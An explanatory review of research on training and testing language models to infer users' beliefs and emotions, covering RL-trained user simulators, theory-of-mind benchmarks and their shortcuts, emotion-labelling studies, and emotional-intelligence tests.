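In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a judge or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wu and colleagues think that scoring each simulated reply only on how well it matches the real one gives the model too little information. Suppose the real reply expresses sympathy for wildfire victims, opposes the government's policy and is sarcastic. A simulated reply that gets only the sympathy right may score the same as one that gets only the sarcasm right, and neither score shows which part to keep.

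HumanLM therefore learns to produce states as well as replies. It uses six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the model has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | People must earn loyalty |
| Goal | What the person is trying to do with the reply | Offer support to the poster |
| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Fairness over efficiency |
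| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a named target | Somewhat against a carbon tax |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation at the government |
| Communication | Tone and structure | Blunt, with little explanation |

During training, the model reads a profile of the user and the post or conversation the user replied to, but not the reply. It then writes four descriptions of the user's state on one dimension. The judge, GPT-5 mini, sees the reply, picks out one to three key points on that dimension, and rates how well each description covers them, from 0 to 1. Each description's score is its average coverage minus a penalty for unsupported or conflicting content, with a minimum of zero. The judge compares the four descriptions side by side because a judge that sees them one at a time may give a vague description and a precise one the same top mark.

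The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the four versions score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first version more likely and the last less likely. The same method also trains the model to write full replies. After training, the model writes out its reasoning about the user's states, selects which of them to emphasise, and writes a reply based on them.

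The definition of belief limits what HumanLM can learn about a user like the one with the spreadsheet. Under its instructions, a belief must be a general view of the world, not a view about a specific target or event. "The open file is the corrected one" would not qualify, and it doesn't fit any of the other five dimensions either.

### How close the replies came

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of about 216,000 replies from 26,000 users. The replies are comments on YouTube news videos, Amazon book reviews, opinions on personal disputes from Reddit, responses to political blogs, messages to AI assistants, and Enron emails. They trained HumanLM on most of the benchmark and tested it on a small held-out part. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results.

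HumanLM beat the best competing method on all six kinds of material, by an average of 16.3% in relative terms. Its average score was only 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the strongest alternative overall. The simulated replies were clearly far from the real ones, although the judge's instructions called for strict scoring, so a score of 13 doesn't mean that 87% of the content was wrong.

The gain was smallest, at 4.3%, on messages to AI assistants, which are the most relevant to anyone building an assistant. On these messages, reinforcement learning on replies alone matched users' states slightly better than HumanLM did, averaging 11.4 against 10.8, and was ahead on both beliefs and emotions. The models had no user profiles here, which may have made it harder for HumanLM to show an advantage.

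In a further study, 111 people recruited online answered questions about themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and compared it with three simulated replies. They rated HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% for the original model with reasoning and 27.9% for a model trained on replies alone. Three equally good models would each win about a third of the time. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own.

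The participants also described the stance, emotion, belief, value and goal behind their own replies. Wu and colleagues report how similar the simulated replies were to the participants' replies, but not how well the states HumanLM generated matched these descriptions. A simulated reply can resemble a real one even if the model attributed the wrong reasons to the person who wrote the real one.

### A thought and a rating before each message

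In October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues) applied a similar idea to what users think of an assistant's answers. Users often don't say what they think, and one who notices that an answer is incomplete may just rephrase the request. The simulator therefore writes a "latent evaluation state" before each user message after the first, then bases the message on both that state and the conversation so far.

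The state has up to five parts. The simulator writes a first-person thought about the answer, records whether the assistant followed the instruction, and rates the answer from 1 to 5. It then labels the user's reaction as critique, praise or neutral, and summarises any critique or praise in a few words.

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues filtered it to about 136,000 conversations and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a user state for each of about 239,000 user messages. They then trained Gemma 3 models to reproduce each state and the message that followed it. The models still learn by imitation, but they imitate Gemini's account of the user's reasons as well as the user's words.

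The table gives the results for the model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Measure | Prompted to act as a user | Trained on messages | Trained on states and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the statistics of users' writing (1 is identical) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Perplexity on users' real messages (lower is better) | 13.4 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| Critiquing when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
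| Correlation with Gemini's ratings | 0.37 | – | 0.43 |
| Correlation with real users' ratings | 0.30 | – | 0.40 |

Perplexity measures how hard the next token is to predict. A perplexity of 3 means the prediction is as hard as choosing among three equally likely tokens. Adding states lowered perplexity at all three model sizes, but the largest model's writing became slightly less like real users' writing by the statistical measure.

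Simulators with states were also slightly worse than plain imitation at matching real users' criticism of the assistant, mostly because they missed more of it. The largest simulator reproduced 56% of real users' critiques with states and 61% without.

Naous and colleagues also trained the 12-billion-parameter model to write only the rating before each message, without the thoughts. Its critique score was 76.4, higher than with the full state or with no state. Its ratings also agreed better with Gemini's, but its writing was less realistic than with the full state. The thoughts seem to help the simulator write like a user more than they help it identify an unhappy one.

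The last row of the table is the best evidence that the simulator learned something about real users, because it uses ratings people gave after working with an assistant on mathematics or a document, in 909 conversations. Across the three model sizes, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators. The advantage was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation in users' ratings unexplained.

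### Using the ratings to train an assistant

Developers who train an assistant on simulated conversations usually need a separate judge to score its answers. Naous and colleagues instead used the simulator's own ratings to train a small assistant, and measured how many items it satisfied on checklists written for each task.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Checklist items satisfied |
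|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Separate judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Trained with states | Separate judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Trained with states | Its own ratings | 2.45 | 41.4% |

Before this training, the assistant satisfied 28.8% of the items. Removing the judge and using the simulator's ratings instead cut the computation by more than half without making the assistant worse. Developers can also get this saving with a prompted simulator. Training the simulator on latent states added less than one percentage point to the assistant's score.

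### When another model supplies the states

Gemini saw each user's next message before writing the state that supposedly led to that message. Its instructions were to "reverse-engineer" the state from the message and the quality of the assistant's answer. This can leave a lot to the labelling model's interpretation, as one example in the prompt shows. A user asks for a script that uses the tool awk, but the assistant uses grep instead. The user replies "ok that works" and asks how to run the script every night. In the sample label, the user thinks the assistant ignored the instruction, and the answer gets a 3 out of 5.

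This user may have noticed the change, overlooked it, or not cared which tool the script used, and the message fits all three possibilities. A simulator trained on such labels learns to attribute an unspoken complaint to users wherever Gemini would.

About 85% of the labels record a neutral reaction, meaning the user neither praised nor criticised the answer, so those ratings depend heavily on how Gemini assessed the answer. The critique scores and the first set of correlations in the table also treat Gemini's labels as correct, so a simulator that had learned Gemini's mistakes would score well on both measures.

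HumanLM's training stays closer to the evidence because its judge scores states against a real reply instead of inventing them. But the judge can reward only what the reply expresses. If the spreadsheet user wrote "never mind", a judge could give full marks to "frustrated with the assistant" even if the user was just short of time. The problem is worse when an employee hides their anger in an email, because a model that correctly inferred the anger would lose marks.

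Over many users, some replies reveal the reasons behind them, so a model can learn real patterns from this kind of training. Using several judges also guards against any one judge's quirks. Gemini 3 Pro ranked the models in the same order as Claude did on the political material. But judges that all read the same reply may misread it in the same way.

Hou and colleagues' simulator first generated a shopper's state and then generated behaviour to fit it, so the labels are correct by construction for the simulated shoppers. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these shopping sessions to infer the states from the behaviour. In a test of inferring what mattered most to real shoppers, adding the trained model's inferred states to the behaviour data raised accuracy from 65.2% to 78.7%, while adding states inferred without this training lowered it to 61.2%. The training evidently carried over to real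 people. However, the link between state and behaviour in the training data came from a language model, and it could misrepresent how shoppers think in ways that this test doesn't reveal.

Developers could avoid relying on a model's guesses by training on thoughts that users themselves reported, or on material where the right answer is certain.

### Puzzles with known answers

The events in a false-belief story determine what each character believes, so a program can check a model's answers and reward correct ones without a judge. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether small models trained this way acquire a general skill.

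In *ToM-RL* (April 2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Models gained two points for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and received a smaller reward for using the correct format. The best model's score on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of beliefs about beliefs, rose from 40.7% to 84.5%, above GPT-4o's 69%. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions, which ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks, rose from 17.8% to 94.5%. The training questions went only as far as the third order.

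Some of the results looked suspicious. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote answers 88% shorter, yet its accuracy nearly doubled. The smallest model scored 85.8% on fourth-order questions, which should be the hardest, but only 70.8% on the benchmark as a whole.

In July 2025, Sarangi and Salam reported the same reversal in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of three datasets. The table shows the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM before and after training on the first three orders.

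| Order of question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

None of the seven trained models did significantly better than the original model on OpenToM, a dataset that Sarangi and Salam had kept out of the training. The trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the original scored 59.2%. Training on FANToM's two-option questions raised accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 43% to 40.9%, on questions about the same conversations that asked for a list of who knew something. A model that had learned to track what each person knew should have improved on both kinds of question.

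Lu and colleagues later revised their paper and retitled it *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers had worked about as well, scoring 86.5% on Hi-ToM, and they warned that a high score does not prove that a model reasons about minds. But their best model had learned more than a bare pattern. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when they gave it that model's written reasoning with the conclusions removed.

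### Better puzzles

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut that explains the reversal. On Hi-ToM, a model can ignore everyone except the outermost person in the question and answer with the object's location when that person left the room. This rule gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they examined, including all those used for training in the 2025 dispute. Questions that only require tracking locations were especially vulnerable, while questions about intentions were much less so.

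When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, one of the four, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 62% to 94.3%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Training on the datasets in which they had found no shortcuts worked better. On OpenToM, the model scored 46.4% before training, 83.1% after fine-tuning on answers, 89.1% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and 78.7% after reinforcement learning without it. They report that the version trained with reasoning also transferred better to unfamiliar material.

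This weakens the broad conclusion of Sarangi and Salam, whose models had learned from flawed data. But the 89.1% came after training on OpenToM, so it can't be compared with the roughly 60% their models scored without training on it. Failing to find a shortcut also doesn't prove that none exists. The UserHarness rules scored over 90% without any language model on two of the four datasets that passed, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM.

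Learning to identify beliefs may not be enough either, since a model can correctly identify what someone believes and still mispredict what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by training models to write rules that connect perception, belief and action. For example, if Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. For the spreadsheet user, the rule would be that someone who mistakes the open file for the corrected one will report its old total as a new failure. An assistant that had learned to connect beliefs with actions could infer the false belief from the complaint. Puzzles about milk and moved objects may not teach this, but training on conversations between people with mismatched beliefs would come closer.

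## Inferring what a user feels

The events in a false-belief story determine what each character believes, but not what anyone feels. Two people can find the same mistake in a spreadsheet, and one may be furious while the other is relieved to have caught it in time. To infer a feeling, a model also has to work out what the event meant to the person.

Feelings are also harder to name than beliefs. A user either has the old copy open or doesn't, but "annoyed", "frustrated" and "fed up" overlap, and a person may feel several things at once. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 people's accounts of recent emotional events and the writers' own labels for what they had felt. Positive emotions appeared in 456 accounts and negative ones in 771, so at least 227 writers had felt both.

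A text may express a different emotion from the one its writer feels. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) gathered 7,200 social-media posts from 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion caused by the event they wrote about and the emotion they had expressed in the post. The main emotion differed between the two labels in about 10% of all posts, 2% of posts that expressed joy and 13% of posts that expressed anger. Writers tended to leave out negative feelings but rarely added feelings they hadn't had.

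### From an event to a feeling

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions arise from how people evaluate events. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, give the example of Amy, whose local state college rejects her. She will be disappointed if she wanted to go there, but less so if she is sure she will get in on her second attempt. She may feel regret if she blames her own application.

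A model can apply the theory by inferring what happened, whether it mattered to the person's goals, whether it helped or hurt them, who caused it, and how certain the outcome is. It has to infer these as the person sees them, even where the person is mistaken. For the message "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself", the inferences differ under each reading.

| Question | Looking at the old copy | Has found a real error | Has run out of time |
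|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, as the user sees it? | The assistant reported a correction, but the total hasn't changed | The corrected sheet still has a mistake in it | The sheet isn't ready and the deadline is close |
| Did it matter? | Yes, the user needs the right total | Yes, the user might have relied on a wrong figure | Yes, and more so every minute |
| Did it help or hurt? | Hurt | Hurt | Hurt |
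| Who caused it? | The assistant, in the user's view | The assistant | Mainly the deadline |
| How certain is the outcome? | The correction has failed, in the user's view | This error is certain, but there may be others | The user may still finish in time |
| Likely feeling | Frustration, perhaps a sense of having been misled | Frustration and distrust | Pressure or anxiety |

The questions about cause and certainty distinguish the three readings best, since the event hurts the user in all of them. The first reading also shows why the model should infer the user's belief before the feeling, because the user is frustrated as a result of a false belief.

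The same reasoning also works in reverse. If the user adds "not your fault", they are probably not blaming the assistant, so the deadline is a more likely explanation.

### Testing models on appraisals

Gandhi and colleagues built their test around this chain of causes. They wrote 20 background stories with a language model's help and varied the outcome and two of the character's appraisals, such as whether the outcome suited the character's goals and whether the character felt in control. Each question left out one part of the chain for the reader to infer. The test had 1,280 questions, half of them with a picture of the character's face. About 20 people answered each question, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct.

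The models did about as well as individual participants. In the stories about goals and control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the majority's choice of emotion from four options 62% of the time, compared with 64% for participants. Claude was better than participants at inferring whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) but worse at inferring whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about seven points on average.

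The answers scored as correct here are popular opinions about invented characters, so a model whose opinions are all typical can beat most participants, who each have a few unusual ones. The researchers had good reason not to take the answers from appraisal theory. In the stories about safety and expectation, participants agreed with one another on the emotion 69% of the time, but with the label the theory predicted only 41% of the time.

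Sun and colleagues used written accounts of real events, so they could compare inferences with what the writers reported. Each writer explained how they had interpreted the event, rated it on 22 appraisal scales and chose emotion labels. Five other people then read each of 500 accounts and tried to infer the writer's answers, and six models did the same. The table shows the two strongest general-purpose models. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

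| Measure | Outside readers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.357 |
| Negative emotion labels (F1) | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| Positive emotion labels (F1) | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |

The models did better than the readers on negative emotions but worse on positive ones, often missing that a writer felt hopeful or grateful. The deficit depends partly on the averaging method. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the labels instead of scoring each account separately, Claude matched the readers.

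The models were best at judging whether an event mattered to the writer. They were worst at judging who was responsible, how much control anyone had, and how certain things were. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports a similar pattern in older models, which linked emotions to whether an event served a person's goals but struggled to link them to who was accountable. The spreadsheet assistant's three readings differ in responsibility and certainty, two of the things the models judged least well.

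Having models write out the appraisals first did not reliably help either. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the writers' own explanations, all six predicted the writers' appraisal ratings better. When the models had to use explanations they had generated themselves, which tended to exaggerate the emotion, their scores on negative emotions fell, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, where step-by-step reasoning helped. Gandhi and colleagues' stories state most of the appraisals outright, so a model only has to combine them. With a real account, a model has to guess the appraisals and may then reason from those guesses.

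A model can also label emotions well without relying on appraisals. Sun and colleagues took cases where a writer and a reader had appraised the same event in opposite ways, and replaced the writer's explanation with the reader's. The predictions of GPT-5.2, Claude and Qwen 3.5 mostly shifted in the expected direction. Llama 3.1 8B responded much less, although it had labelled negative emotions better than human readers did. It may have learned which emotions usually go with which situations, in which case it would misjudge a user who reacts unusually.

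### Writers' labels against readers' labels

Most text datasets for training and testing emotion recognition use labels from outside readers, because these are cheap to collect. Treating these labels as correct assumes that readers can tell what writers meant. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 729 posts from 123 American social-media users. The users marked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

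| Labeller | Share of chosen labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's labels found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Readers unlike the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

These figures are averages across the emotions. The models did best because they found more of the authors' emotions, but each label they chose was no more likely to be right than one chosen by a similar reader. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made very little difference.

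Readers and models did well when the author used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed clearly emotional. Since the authors were labelling what their posts expressed, readers and models might have done even worse at identifying what the authors felt.

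Bagdon and colleagues used a simpler list of six emotions and had three people read each of 1,440 posts. Individual readers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the author's own label, and a majority vote raised it only to 0.48. A small model trained on the other posts scored 0.51. Readers agreed with one another more, at 0.57. For joy, they scored 0.82 against one another and 0.58 against the author. Agreement among readers is therefore poor evidence that they have understood the author.

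When the main emotion in the post differed from the one the author had felt, the readers' score fell by 0.25 and the model's by 0.21, although they only had to identify the emotion in the post. The readers' understanding of the event also mattered. Bagdon and colleagues asked authors and readers to describe what had happened, then divided the results into four groups by how similar the descriptions were. Readers scored 0.34 in the least similar group and 0.61 in the most similar. A model trained on the authors' descriptions of the event scored 0.60, while one trained on the posts scored 0.51.

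An assistant has an advantage over a stranger reading a post, because the event that upset the user is often something the assistant did and can check. But it won't know what else happened to the user that day, and even the readers who understood the event best often chose the wrong emotion.

Outsiders may find a model's label for a writer's emotion more convincing than the writer's own. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three coders compared the emotions writers had disclosed with those language models had predicted. By majority vote, they preferred the model's label in 43.7% of cases and the writer's in 40.0%. A developer who treated those votes as correct would rate the models as more accurate than the writers about the writers' own feelings.

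Writers' labels of their own feelings can be wrong too, since people may forget what they felt or prefer not to admit it. Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked careless because nobody else can check whether a label matches what the writer felt. But a person's own answer is still better evidence of what they felt than a stranger's guess.

### Why models do well on emotional-intelligence tests

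The results look much better on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, mostly students, who took the tests when psychologists first validated them.

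| Test | Task | Basis of the correct answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Choose a character's likely emotion, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Choose the two emotions a character feels | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts for handling one's own emotion | Research on coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
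| GECo Management | Choose how to respond to someone else's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The questions for the first three tests are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. The GECo Regulation questions are less likely to have been, because they are under copyright, but the models' lead was just as large on that test.

These scores are compatible with the poor match to writers' labels because the two kinds of study define a correct answer differently. In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the task is to choose what Alfonso is most likely to feel. The correct answer, based on appraisal theory, is relief. Suppose that 60 out of 100 real people in his position would mainly feel relief, while the rest would feel hope, guilt or worry about the replacement. A model that always answers "relief" would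 get full marks on the question but be wrong about 40 of the people. No model could do better from the question alone, because it contains no details that distinguish these people from one another.

The tests also supply evidence that ordinary messages leave out. A GEMOK story describes what the character thinks, does and feels physically, and test-takers choose from a short list of answers. A post about a dove gives readers almost no such information. Still, in both kinds of study, models usually do at least as well as the people they are compared with. They are good at judging what people typically feel, but doing as well as strangers doesn't show much about how well they can judge what a particular person feels.

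Even the official answers can be questionable. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people reviewed a model's STEU answers that had been marked wrong and found some of them reasonable. Expertise also doesn't guarantee agreement with the person concerned. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers came closer than trained experts to support seekers' own ratings of how understood they felt.

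Tests become harder when characters hide their feelings. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on questions written by experts. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of apparent emotions and 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as hurt, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. In Chinese, GPT-5 identified 58% of hidden emotions, so some of the difficulty may come from the English version of the test.

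Recognising a feeling also doesn't ensure a suitable reply. GPT-5 had the second-highest test score in both Chinese and English, but in head-to-head comparisons of emotional conversations it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then list possible solutions. The spreadsheet user with four minutes left might welcome that if the list was short.

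### Emotional cues and survey answers on ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of emotion in real use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt that has a language model answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence. The other 20 check for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". These run only if a related broad classifier has found something, which saves computation because most conversations contain little emotion.

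The researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them, and received 4,076 answers to a survey about users' relationship with ChatGPT. They had both survey answers and enough English conversations for about 400 heavy users of its voice mode. Among these users, those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations. In particular, they more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to the assistant.

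This is evidence that the classifiers detect something real about groups of users. It doesn't show that they are right about any one conversation, because the survey covered users' general attitudes to ChatGPT, not their feelings when they wrote a particular message. A lonely person who only asks for recipes would show no sign of loneliness, while a novelist drafting a lonely character's lines might. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise readings of individuals. The users also chose to answer the survey, so they may not be typical even of heavy users.

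In a separate trial, 981 people completed 28 days of ChatGPT use. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. Participants who had reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues, which is another group-level link between the classifiers' results and self-reports. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues from the assistant than the neutral voice, but not clearly more from the users. A classifier that scored the whole conversation at once could have attributed the assistant's emotional cues to the user.

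In the trial, the classifiers checked each message and flagged a conversation if any message triggered them, so long conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of 50-message conversations. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this bias and ran another analysis to adjust for it.

The trial also can't show that heavy use made people lonelier. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialised less at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more. On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

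## Tests whose correct answers are known

The ChatGPT researchers could not check what a user was feeling in any particular conversation. Other researchers avoid this problem by testing models on invented people, such as Liam in the radish story, whose beliefs follow from the events.

Researchers who write these tests fix the correct answers, called the key, in advance. The answers may come from the events of a story, what a real speaker did next, or a label that several people agreed on. The researchers also have to decide which responses count as correct. For the UserHarness tests, Qian and colleagues accepted only a single option letter and marked anything else wrong. Other researchers let the model write freely, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right word than to the wrong one. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, and it means little unless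 it is compared with the score expected from guessing and the score people get. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points.

A high score is evidence only that the model usually gives the answer marked correct for questions of this kind in this format. The model might still fail in a different setting, be unable to use what it has inferred, or miss a false belief when no question draws attention to it. Some recent tests check for these failures.

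### Whether a model's answers fit together

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind has to be a single account of how mental states cause behaviour. Someone who has one should apply it in the same way to different subjects, such as fruit and films, and should be able to infer actions from beliefs and beliefs from actions.

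In the first test, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and he can't see inside. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes they are, and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of these. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains only fruit he dislikes, so "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a set of rules that combined beliefs, desires and effort, and less well with rules that left any of these out, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

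The researchers then moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination in the fruit world has an exact counterpart at the festival, so a model that applies the same account of behaviour to both should give matching answers. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in one world tracked its answers in the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

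| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Some mismatch is reasonable because these correlations compare probabilities, and someone might be more confident that Jason won't cross a room for no reason than that a festival-goer won't wait for the later film. But this seems unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18 for likes.

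The last test avoids the difficulty because it stays within one world. Muchovej and colleagues showed GPT-4o an action, had it infer the mental state behind it, and compared the result with what its own earlier predictions implied under Bayes' rule. They also ran a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred and tested whether it would predict the original action. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both worlds. An assistant with this fault might read "It's still wrong" and infer that the user has the old copy open, yet predict a thank-you when told that the user has the old copy open. A developer can run the lenient check on any system because it doesn't require an answer key.

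Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to behave similarly, but that is a guess, and far stronger models have appeared since. De Haan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were close to perfect on a classic set of stories about sarcasm, bluffing and the like. Those stories don't test consistency, however, and GPT-4o also did well on the ordinary test.

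### One false-belief test, 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave a single test to many models. In one of its 12 scenarios, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The text ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". They wrote 16 versions of each scenario, varying whether David is there for the move, whether the last sentence says what he thinks or where he looks, which place the text mentions first, and which it mentions last.

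Fourteen of the 41 models, or 34%, were sensitive to what the character would know, meaning that the character's absence reliably shifted the probabilities in the right direction. This is a weak standard, because a model could meet it even if the wrong word often remained more likely. On average, the models chose the right word 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 74.5%, and 613 people scored 82.7%. GPT-3 had already reached about 74.5% on the same passages in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022).

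The figure of 34% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. They came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and many were small. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight points. When Trott and colleagues tried seven larger open models, all seven were sensitive, though the best still scored only 73.4%. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5 because developers disclose too little about how they train them. The method also uses the model's next word as its answer, so a reasoning model would have had no chance to reason first. The results are much more informative about what a model learns from text alone than about a current assistant.

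### From naming a state to using it

Most of the models tested on DialToM could name a speaker's mental state but could not use it to predict how the conversation would continue. The conversations are counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Yadav and colleagues describe each speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other person. In the harder prediction task, they hide the conversation so that a model can't simply pick the option that stays on topic.

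GPT-5 named mental states correctly about 95% of the time but picked the right continuation only about 16% of the time. Random guessing would get 25%, so GPT-5 must have preferred the wrong continuations, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the real one. GPT-5 may reason badly from mental states to behaviour. But people don't always say what a summary of their mental state would suggest, so an invented continuation may fit the summary better than the real one. The people who checked the questions also had more trouble with the real continuation than with the invented ones, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the continuation questions because the checkers' answers were too inconsistent.

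A professional counsellor answered a sample of 20 of the remaining questions and got them all right, which is the best evidence that the questions are fair. A co-author with experience of such conversations got 16 right, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. All 20 questions came from the counselling sessions, so this check doesn't cover the other two kinds of conversation.

Hiding the conversation also makes the task unlike anything an assistant does. When Yadav and colleagues restored the conversation for 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 28% to 65%. GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%, so missing context can't fully explain its failure.

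Li, Shi and Deng's *RecToM* found a similar gap in 336 conversations where one person recommends films to another. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind today's best models. The table gives the five models' average scores.

| Task | Guessing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what the recommender intends by a message | 3.2% | 41.1% | 86.3% |
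| Predict the recommender's next move | 3.2% | 20.5% | 87.4% |
| Identify what the film seeker intends by a message | 6.7% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Predict the film seeker's next move | 6.7% | 30.6% | 85.2% |
| Judge whether a suggested move by the recommender would be effective | 50.0% | 34.8% | 96.4% |

The guessing rates in the first four rows are low because several options can be right at once. Identifying and predicting have the same number of options, so the comparison is fair. The models' scores fall by about half from identifying to predicting, while people's do not fall. It is a little surprising that people can predict a move they haven't seen as well as they can interpret a message in front of them.

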